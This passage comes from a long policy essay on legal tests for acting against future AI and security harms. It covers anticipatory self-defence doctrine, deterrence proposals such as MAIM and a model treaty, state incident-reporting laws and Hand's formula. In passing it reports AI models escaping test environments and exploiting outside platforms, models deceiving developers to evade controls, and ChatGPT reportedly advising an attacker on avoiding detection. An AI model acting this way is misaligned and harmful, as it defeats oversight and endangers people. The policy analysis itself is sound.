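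Force is often the quickest measure, so the test usually permits it last. This protects the rival, because the state has almost two years to discover that the project is harmless or has failed. But a government that lets the deadlines for slower measures pass can then say that only bombing is left. The Model Penal Code limits the necessity defence for people who carelessly created their own emergency, and a similar limit on states would remove the incentive to do nothing until month 23.

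With AI models, the last effective moment to act can come well before any harm. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within minutes, even after misuse has begun, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Its last chance to keep a downloadable model from criminals is therefore before publication.

Construction of the vaccine factory may have to start even earlier, before any model can help amateurs make a virus. AISI found that open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. If the gap is similar for biology, a government that waits to build until a closed model has the dangerous ability will open its factory five to eight months after criminals can download an equivalent model.

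### The Caroline

International lawyers usually trace the right to strike first to a dispute over the burning of an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in December 1837. The ship had been carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada, who held an island in the Niagara River. Before dawn on 30 December, about sixty loyalists crossed the river, set the ship on fire at its wharf in New York State and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing an American, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. New York tried McLeod, a Canadian who had boasted of taking part, for murder, but a jury acquitted him.

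Britain justified the raid as self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard and insisted that the raid had met it.

Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met Webster's requirements. *The Merits of the Case* quotes a historian who concluded that it "hardly met" them, but notes that many others, then and now, have thought it did. The ship was docked for the night, and the British could have tried to stop it in Canadian waters on its next crossing. But the rebels were already fighting, and that crossing might have brought them more guns.

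Webster's formula combines two different requirements. "No moment for deliberation" requires imminence in the sense that the harm is near. Read literally, it would rule out the Caroline raid, since a colonel had time to plan it and gather the boats, and almost any other planned operation. "No choice of means" requires that the state have no alternatives left, which can happen long before the enemy attacks.

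The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state may use force in self-defence only after an attack has begun. Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, describes the prevailing view as also allowing force against an imminent attack.

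Hayward finds support for that view in the Security Council's reaction to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. On his reading, the Council unanimously condemned the attack because it did not meet the imminence requirement, not because anticipatory self-defence is always unlawful. This reason does not appear in the resolution, but Britain's ambassador told the Council, in words close to Webster's, that Israel had faced no instant or overwhelming necessity.

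### The 2002 security strategy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States argued that Webster's standard was out of date. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the September 2002 National Security Strategy, notes that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. It argues that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide their weapons and use them without warning, so the United States would "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act first if necessary, even if it did not know when or where the enemy would attack.

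The first half of this argument fits the last-opportunity test. If a weapon gives no warning before use, the last chance to stop it may come while it is still in a warehouse. But the strategy also allowed the United States to act before its last chance. It held that the case for acting grows with the size of the threat, which is closer to an expected-harm test.

Brookings (2002), a Washington think tank, objected that the administration had stretched the word "pre-emption". The term normally means using force against an imminent attack, and international law has long accepted such force. The strategy extended the term to preventive war, in which a state uses force to keep a threat from growing, without evidence of an imminent attack.

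Six months later the United States invaded Iraq. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and worked there until the UN withdrew them days before the war. Inspections were therefore a milder measure that had been available and had not failed. Even if Iraq had still had a weapons programme, the invasion would not have passed the last-opportunity test unless inspections had been about to become useless.

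### Schmitt's window and Bethlehem's factors

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, proposed a stricter version of the idea. Under his test, a state may strike first if an attack is almost certain, only force will stop it, and the state is acting in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively. That window may close hours or months before the attack. The requirement of near certainty separates Schmitt's test from the 2002 strategy, because a state that knows only that an enemy might attack some day may not strike, even if its window is closing fast.

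Hayward applies the idea to cyberattacks, arguing that those serious enough to count as "armed attacks" are also the most likely to be detectable well before anyone runs the code. This answers critics who doubted that a defender could ever see a window, since malicious code runs in seconds. AI may since have weakened his argument. In the AISI tests reported in December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated network within hours, although nobody was defending it. If attackers can prepare in hours what used to take months, defenders have less time to act.

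In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups such as terrorists. Principle 8 lists five factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent. The British government adopted these factors in 2017. They show how a lawyer might analyse the rival state's AI project, although Bethlehem did not write them for disputes between states.

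| Factor in Principle 8 | The rival's project, two years from completion |
|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | No known plan to attack, and no finished system |
| Probability of an attack | Unknown, because it depends on the rival's intent |
| Whether the attack belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity | No, unless the rival is already attacking |
| Likely scale of the attack and its damage | Possibly enormous |
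| Likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively with less collateral harm | High: the state can still impose an export ban or negotiate |

The last factor is a version of the last-opportunity test, but it is only one of five, and Bethlehem does not say how much each should count. A government could let the scale of the possible damage outweigh the other four. Principle 8 also allows a state to call an attack imminent without specific evidence of where it will happen or what form it will take, if the state has a reasonable and objective basis for doing so. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, called Bethlehem's principles "dangerous departures" from existing law.

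### When a closing window licenses preventive war

The most serious objection to the test is that a determined government can always find a window that is about to close. Israel said in 1981 that it had to bomb the Iraqi reactor before Iraq put nuclear fuel into it, because a later strike would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The deadline was real, but it was the last convenient date to destroy a reactor. Iraq was years from having a bomb and had not decided to attack anyone with one.

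A state's "last chance" can therefore mean the last chance to stop an attack that the enemy has decided on, which is what Schmitt requires, or the last chance to stop an enemy from becoming able to attack. If the second meaning counts, every country whose neighbour is growing stronger would be allowed to go to war while it can still win. In a study of the conflict between Iran and Israel, Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that states have already turned anticipatory self-defence from a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force.

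Windows for preventive action have closed without the feared attack following. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals, and neither has used a nuclear weapon in war. Two cases are weak evidence, and the world came close to nuclear war in 1962, but they show that a state can lose its last chance to prevent a capability without suffering the harm it feared.

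Those who favour early action on AI can reply that a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be different. If the first country to build one could immediately disarm everyone else, a rival's last chance to defend itself would come before the system was built. This is the best argument for extending the test to AI development, but it holds only if superintelligence would give its owner that power and the owner would use it or lose control of the system.

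### Deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They treat both claims as serious possibilities and expect states to act on them. A rival that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have other states at its mercy. Large data centres are hard to hide and, they argue, relatively easy to disrupt. A government that bids for dominance must therefore expect others to disable its project before it nears completion, so it should not try.

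*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, for a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It argues that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states agree on a ladder of possible responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. It favours covert or non-violent disruption and considers physical attacks probably unnecessary. It argues against letting the standoff last for decades, since each side would have a growing incentive to accept verification in return for safety from sabotage.

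Under MAIM, unlike the last-opportunity test, a state announces its threat years in advance and hopes never to carry it out. A successful threat does much less harm than a strike, but it is not obviously lawful, because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself. Sabotage that causes no physical damage may not count as "force", but it can still violate the other state's sovereignty.

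The weak point of the proposal is its trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the trigger depends on the beliefs of the most nervous government. Radar can confirm a nuclear launch, but nobody can identify the day a training programme becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and which no technical fix will settle.

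Outsiders cannot see how close a project is to completion, so a state that follows this logic needs a large margin and has to strike early. Suppose it estimates that a project will be completed in 24 months, but the estimate could be wrong by a year either way. If a strike takes a month to prepare, the state must start preparing by month 11 instead of month 23. Uncertainty therefore brings the deadline forward, even though it should make the state more hesitant to strike.

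### Article XII of a model treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A model treaty on the book's website would ban developing superintelligence. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions", up to and including military strikes, against any state or group that breaks the ban.

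The trigger is "credible evidence" that someone "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" forbidden activities. "Imminently" applies to the start of the forbidden work, not to the harm. A country about to begin a ten-year project would meet the condition even if the danger were ten years away. The drafters justify this by the scale and speed of the threat, which they think may make pre-emptive action a form of self-defence under Article 51.

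A state may use the power only when action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort, after trying trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate. An executive council reviews each action afterwards and can refer an unjustified one for sanctions.

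These rules are clearer than MAIM's trigger, because the parties would define the forbidden activities in advance and set up a body to verify them. But the duty to try milder measures first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A state that believes it is at its last opportunity will always consider the situation time-sensitive, so the exception could leave the duty with no effect. The review also comes too late to help people harmed by the bombing.

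Article XII would also cover countries that had not signed. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. If a party destroyed a non-member's data centre, the non-member could still call the strike an illegal attack, and it would not have promised to refrain from reprisals. The clause is easier to defend between members, since a state that joins accepts the risk of enforcement against itself.

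### Judging necessity by forecast

Grimal and Pollard take a different position in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), proposing that an advanced AI system should be able to lawfully authorise force against a grave threat even years before it becomes imminent. They admit that current law generally forbids this because force must be a last resort. In their example, a state in 2021 foresees a threat that may not appear until 2029. If necessity is assessed in 2021, force cannot be the last resort because the state still has eight years to try other means.

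Grimal and Pollard would let the AI system assess whether force will be necessary in 2029. If the system has calculated every possible move and found that force will then be unavoidable, the state may act now, provided that acting sooner causes less harm. The system would have to account for the aftermath of the war. They compare it to a chess program that works out the endgame before choosing an opening.

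Grimal and Pollard's proposal is flawed because a state can predict much less than a chess player can. Both chess players see the whole board, and the rules never change. A state sees only part of its rival's position, and in eight years the rival may get a new government, run out of money or sign a treaty. Forecasts about AI have failed over much shorter periods, as AISI's prediction about its hardest test network did. Their proposal would also give up the main benefit of the last-opportunity test, which is that a state uses the remaining time to find out whether it is wrong.

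Other international lawyers think that AI changes little in this area of law. Whether a use of force amounts to an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, not on whether a person or a machine decided on it or whether either was mistaken. States will still have to work out what "imminent" means for new weapons, as they did for earlier ones. But this view gives a state no wider right to strike first when its forecast comes from a computer.

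In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), Lubin points out that international law concentrates on how wars start and how armies fight them, and barely regulates the earlier years of peacetime preparation, including the development of military AI. He wants lawyers to address that period through special treaties or new readings of existing rules. At present, the fearful state has few legal grounds in month 2 to demand that its rival end the project. Its only claim under the law on the use of force arises much later, when violence may be the one effective measure left. A treaty on AI development would give the state something to enforce while milder measures still had time to work.

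### Missing red lines and false last chances

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They call its stability ambiguous and its risk of war high. The arrangement works only while governments can see into rival projects and disrupt them. Both are probably possible now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If developers learn to train one with far fewer, a state could lose its window to act without noticing.

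Security creates a related difficulty. Barnett and Scher point out that the leading projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but open enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt. When a company improves its defences against theft, rival governments may suspect that its government is preparing to race ahead unobserved, and each improvement can give them a reason to strike before the next one.

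Frequent alarms make a mistake likely over time. Suppose a government has a 10% chance each year of wrongly deciding that its last window is closing. Its chance of making this mistake at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If two rivals each have this error rate, the chance that at least one of them errs in that time rises to about 88%. These figures are invented and treat the years as independent, but they show why a rule that looks safe on one occasion can be dangerous as a standing policy.

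If the state prepares to strike in month 23, the rival may also find out and strike in month 22. A country that speeds up its own AI project shortens the time its rivals think they have left to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to build an AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the losers, and they recommend cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence instead.

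Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that states will feel these fears whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, and that discussing thresholds openly makes an accidental war less likely. This is a fair defence of talking about escalation in advance, but it gives less support to a threat whose trigger nobody has defined.

A government that worries about a rival's pre-emption can also try to appear less threatening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An adversary would attack only if it thought it likely enough that AI can give one country lasting dominance, that the United States will get there first, and that it would then abuse its position. If the adversary puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees a 12% chance that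 all three are true. Reassurance that cut the last figure to 10% would reduce the total to 3%.

Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, public commitments that would be damaging to break and limits on what American AI systems can do. They recognise that a country might break its promises once it became dominant, because it would have little to fear from a damaged reputation and a future president may not share the present one's intentions. They do not assume that a country could achieve dominance, since it would also have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. Expert views on the likelihood of preventive war vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

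### Shortening the response time

Most of these dangers come from having to decide early on poor evidence, and a faster intervention allows a later decision. If the government with the 12-month vaccine project keeps a half-equipped factory ready, so that production needs only three more months, it can start as late as month 21 instead of month 12. That gives it nine more months to learn whether amateurs can use the model to make a virus.

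The rollback and shutdown controls that the World Internet Conference recommends would do the same for AI systems already in use. Barnett and Scher want an international version, which they call an Off Switch. Governments would build the legal and technical means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and would decide separately whether and when to use them. If two states could both rely on it, they would have less reason to bomb each other's data centres, because neither would have to act while the evidence was still poor.

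Setting up the switch could take years, because countries would have to locate the advanced chips, agree on inspections and test the system. A rival that expects to win the race may refuse to take part. If the work took three years and the rival's system were two years away, the last useful day to start would have been a year ago.

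## Fixed time windows

Under a fixed window, a harm counts only if people expect it within a stated period. If W is the length of the window and H the threat horizon, the rule permits an intervention when H ≤ W, and W is the same for every measure. The last-opportunity test also compares H with a limit, but that limit varies with the measure. Including a safety margin, it is one hour for blocking an account and 18 months for a vaccine factory that takes a year to build.

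A reporting clock sets the number of days between discovering an incident and the deadline for telling an authority. This can make it look like a window, but it doesn't limit how far away a future harm may be.

```
reporting clock   incident ... discovery |--- 15 days ---| report due
fixed window      today |------------ 6 months ----------| later harms don't count
```

Most of the periods in AI law are deadlines. A few are neither deadlines nor windows for judging future risk, such as the 30 days of access to new models before release that a US order of June 2026 envisages. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to setting a window, because it asks developers to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

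### Clocks in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

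New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | In force | Ordinary deadline | What starts the clock | Deadline if the risk is imminent |
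|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Concluding that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 24 hours |
| Illinois | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 24 hours |

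When a reporting window starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on 4 March a developer has facts pointing to an incident, and it finishes its investigation on 25 March. In New York the report is due on 7 March. In California it is due on 19 March if "discovering" an incident means learning the facts, or on 9 April if it means confirming them.

Neither the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), nor the final New York text on the New York State Senate website defines "imminent", though both define plainer words such as "property". Suppose thieves steal a model and injure someone with its help, and experts think the thieves could use it to make a virus within a year. The developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities if "imminent" means that the danger is present, but 15 days in California if it means that the harm is near.

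Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the RAISE Act lets regulators write rules for carrying it out, so New York could settle the question by regulation. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers.

In both states, the 24-hour rule covers few dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require actual harm. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

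The definition of "catastrophic risk" has no time limit. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a foreseeable catastrophe in 2040 counts. Large developers must publicly describe how they manage such risks, and every three months they must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

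These duties fit the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that the law aims to give policymakers more evidence about AI risks. A reporting deadline lets officials hear about an incident while they can still investigate it. The deadline doesn't determine whether anyone may act on a danger before an incident occurs.

### California's proposed shutdown power

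In November 2026 a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would not help with incidents that developers don't have to report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Developers must report such an escape only if it injures someone, does enormous damage or fits the deception category. The panel therefore also recommended widening the list of reportable incidents.

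The panel's proposal would also let officials halt a model immediately, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and officials would have to lift it once the imminent danger had passed. The legislature would have to approve the power first.

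Under this proposal, "imminent" would help decide whether officials may act, not just how quickly a company must report. In the near-harm sense, officials could rarely cite imminence to act against a model that nobody has yet misused. In the present-danger sense, they could act as soon as a dangerous model existed, but they might never have to lift the order, because the danger could last as long as the model did. A stated period would avoid both results. For instance, officials could halt a model if they expected a catastrophe within 60 days, and renew the order only with fresh evidence.

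### The eight escalation criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it? |
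| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

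An incident leads to escalation, to a milder alert or to no international response. None of the criteria depends on whether a harm will occur within a certain number of months. The only time window, in the fourth criterion, covers past incidents. It lets officials add up incidents that seem minor individually, such as the sexualised deepfakes that users of the chatbot Grok produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour.

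The third criterion deals with future harm by listing events that always require escalation, regardless of how much harm has followed. Its model is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. Officials do not have to estimate when harm will occur, but they can respond only to events on the list.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. One of those three was OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, which did not meet the first criterion because AI might have detected the danger but had not caused it. That judgement predates the chat extracts published in September, in which ChatGPT reportedly advised her on avoiding detection. A reviewer who accepted the extracts might now decide that the incident meets the first criterion. Ten cases are too few to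 show how often the criteria would fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might classify some of them differently.

Some harms are continuous, which makes it hard to say when an incident begins. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A forward-looking window would always include such a harm, so it would not help officials decide when to respond. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. That would first require agreement on what to count, since each company now uses its own categories.

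### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. It is a true window because it runs forward from a decision to a danger. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted it to be at least a year, so that inspectors could notice an attempt to build a bomb and governments would have time to respond.

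The deal itself contains no one-year rule. The negotiators turned the year into limits that inspectors could check. Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 older centrifuges, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. A rough calculation shows how the limits relate to the year:

```
enrichment work for one bomb, starting from natural uranium   about 5,000 units
work per centrifuge                                           about 0.9 units a year
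work by 5,060 centrifuges                                     about 4,550 units a year
breakout time                                                 5,000 ÷ 4,550 = about 13 months
```

Starting from low-enriched uranium would save much of this work, which is why the deal also capped the stockpile.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites that June. For more than two years, then, Iran had been within weeks of having the material for a bomb but had apparently not decided to make one, and breakout time does not measure that intent.

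A government could apply the same idea to a rival's AI project by estimating how long the rival would need to train a dangerous model with the chips it has. But physics fixes the amount of enrichment work a bomb requires, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a limit on chips that gave a one-year warning today would give about four months' warning in a year and six weeks' in two years. To keep the one-year warning, inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and the rival would have to agree each time.

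### The "foreseeable future" of a species

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 covers species in danger of extinction and "threatened" species, which are likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future". Congress did not define that phrase. Under a 2024 regulation, the foreseeable future extends as far as the government can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats to a species and how the species will respond. A 2019 version required the threats and responses to be "likely".

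The period therefore varies by species. The Fish and Wildlife Service looked 45 years ahead when it listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008, because it thought forecasts of melting sea ice were reliable over that period. Another agency looked to the end of the century when it listed some populations of bearded seals in 2012. Federal appeals courts upheld both decisions.

For AI, the same approach would give different periods for different predictions. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months, so officials could reasonably look about half a year ahead when predicting how an existing ability will spread. AISI's failed forecast about its hardest test network shows that they could not look as far ahead when predicting a new ability.

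When this approach is applied to AI, the less anyone understands a danger, the shorter the foreseeable future becomes and the fewer harms count. A developer could shorten that period further by not studying its models. Polar bears are unlikely to go extinct suddenly, even in the distant future that nobody can forecast well, because ice melts over decades. But an AI system can gain a dangerous ability in one training run, so the period that is hardest to predict may need the most caution.

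### The case for a window

A fixed window is easier to understand than an imminence rule. If OpenAI promised to report credible plans to attack within 90 days, reviewers would not have to interpret "imminent", and users would know roughly what would be reported. An auditor could sample flagged chats and compare each estimated attack date with what the reviewer did. Two reviewers who agreed on the date would also have to agree on whether it fell within the window, whatever they felt about the person.

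A window also limits the use of distant threats as a pretext. If a rule had allowed preventive war only against attacks expected within six months, the 2002 forecast that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade could not have justified the invasion.

But a window is only as objective as the forecast compared with it. The American health programme Medicare pays for hospice care when doctors certify that a patient will probably die within six months if the illness runs its normal course. In a fraud case against the hospice company AseraCare, a doctor working for the government read patients' records and disagreed with many of the certifications. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a reasonable disagreement between doctors does not make a certification false. An auditor of a 90-day rule for chatbots would face the same difficulty with far less data than doctors have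 about dying patients.

Reporting clocks are easier to audit than time windows based on a predicted attack because they start from an event that has already happened. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when they decided whether to report. An investigator can check these entries against emails and system logs.

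### Harms outside the window

A 180-day window excludes a 30% chance of an epidemic on day 181 but includes a 30% chance of a small fraud on day 180. Defenders of windows can reply that speed limits and voting ages also have sharp cutoffs, and that the epidemic will enter the window tomorrow. That is a good reply when a day's delay does little harm, but not when the necessary measure takes longer than the window to carry out.

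In the case of the rival state, the dangerous system should be ready in month 24, so a six-month window opens in month 18.

| Measure | Time needed | Latest useful start | First start under a six-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | 18 months | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| Treaty with inspections | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Military strike | 1 month | Month 23 | Month 18 |

The window opens a year too late for the export ban and six months too late for the treaty, but five months before the state needs to decide on a strike. A rule meant to restrain the state would leave it with little except force. To avoid this, the window must be at least as long as the response time plus a safety margin, or it must apply only to severe measures so that governments can negotiate and restrict exports earlier.

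The rule also ignores the size of the harm. It covers a single threat to assault someone next week but not a plausible plan to release a virus next year. A company could set different windows for different types of harm, but it would need a reason for the length of each one.

### Gaming a deadline

Anyone who knows the length of a window can plan around it. If a chatbot user learns that a company reports only attacks planned for the next 90 days, he can claim a later date or give none. A developer has more control because it chooses when to release its model. If it had to warn the government only about harms expected within six months, it could schedule the release for month seven and delay disclosing a worrying test result, even though someone might steal the model in the meantime.

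Governments can manipulate forecasts to fit a fixed time window. In September 2002 a British government dossier claimed that Iraqi forces could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The figure described how fast an army could act once ordered, not when an attack was likely. A government could cite a similarly short preparation time to claim that a threat falls within a six-month window.

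Developers can also manipulate when a time window starts. If a California developer thinks it "discovers" an incident only when its investigation ends, it has an incentive to investigate slowly. New York's "reasonable belief" standard reduces this incentive, but a company can still keep the window from starting by not reading its logs.

### When AI changes faster than the calendar

A fixed time window that gives enough warning one year may give too little the next. Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks eight times as long as today's, which takes three doublings of task length. That would take 24 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, but only about 14 months at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months.

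A government with a one-year window that relied on the slower estimate would start to act in month 12. If the faster estimate was right, it would then have two months left instead of twelve. If it had checked the revised estimate in month 3, it would have found the danger 11 months away, already inside the window. A fixed window is therefore safer if officials have to repeat the forecast every few months, which costs little compared with most of the measures the window would trigger.

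Faster AI progress makes forecasts a year ahead less reliable, which might favor shorter windows, but it does not shorten the time needed to pass laws or build factories. If a vaccine factory still takes a year to build, a government that shortens its window to match the pace of AI will start building too late.

### Longer windows for graver harms

An obvious fix is to use longer windows for worse harms. An office could count a possible assault only if it might happen within weeks, but count a possible pandemic up to ten years ahead. This would have helped with the 2025 biorisk survey, in which experts did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists until after 2030, although one already had. That error would have mattered much less with a ten-year window, which would have included the danger, than with a one-year window, which would have excluded it.

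The longer window also gives people more reason to exaggerate. If the window is ten years for a pandemic but only a few weeks for an assault, anyone who wants to act early has an incentive to describe the danger as a pandemic. The harms with the longest windows also have the least reliable forecasts, because they are so rare that there are few past cases to check predictions against.

One way to limit exaggeration is to shorten the window as the intervention becomes harsher. The periods below are invented.

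| Expected harm | Tests, warnings and preparation | Temporary restrictions | Arrest or force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person seriously hurt | 6 months | 1 month | Days |
| Dozens of deaths | 2 years | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Hundreds of thousands of deaths | 10 years | 3 years | 2 months |

Under this table, the state could ban chip exports to its rival today if it had credible evidence that the finished system might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not bomb the project before month 22. If a developer's tests suggested that its model could help somebody make a biological weapon within two years, the developer or a government could hold the model back now. A chatbot company could look into a credible threat to kill one person in five months. The police would have to wait to arrest the user based on the forecast alone, but could arrest him earlier if the threat itself was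 a crime.

The table still has abrupt cutoffs, now between sizes of harm as well as between dates. SB 53 already has a cutoff by size of harm, since a foreseeable incident that would kill 50 people is not a catastrophic risk under the law and one that would kill 51 is. Adding rows would make the cutoffs less abrupt, but each row would make the rule harder to remember and easier to dispute.

The table also omits probability. Two possible pandemics forecast for the same year get the same window even if one has a 40% chance of happening and the other 0.01%. Officials could add a minimum probability to each cell, but they would then be weighing the chance and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it, with the date as one more consideration.

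## Probability and severity tests

An expected-harm test has no cutoff date. A harm's timing matters only if it changes the harm's probability or size, or the burden of preventing it. The best-known version of the test comes from a court case about an accident in New York harbour.

### Hand's formula

On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat if their crews had known it was leaking, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours.

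In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge broke away from its moorings, and its owner sought compensation from the companies whose men had retied the lines shortly before. The American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He made the answer depend on the probability that a barge will break away (P), the injury it will then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B < P × L.

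Hand recognised that the danger changes from day to day, and is greater if a storm threatens or if tugs are constantly moving barges in a crowded harbour. He did not mention a period of time. He also wrote that the barge must not become the attendant's "prison". The court held only that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss.

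As an invented example, suppose an attendant costs $10 a day and a sinking costs $50,000. If the chance of a sinking that he could prevent is 1 in 1,000 on a busy weekday, his presence is worth $50 and the owner should pay for it. If the chance is 1 in 20,000 on a quiet Sunday, his presence is worth $2.50 and the owner need not keep him aboard.

The formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only a share E, the comparison becomes B < E × P × L. An export ban that halves the chance of a disaster is worth half as much as one that prevents it.

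### *Dennis v. United States*

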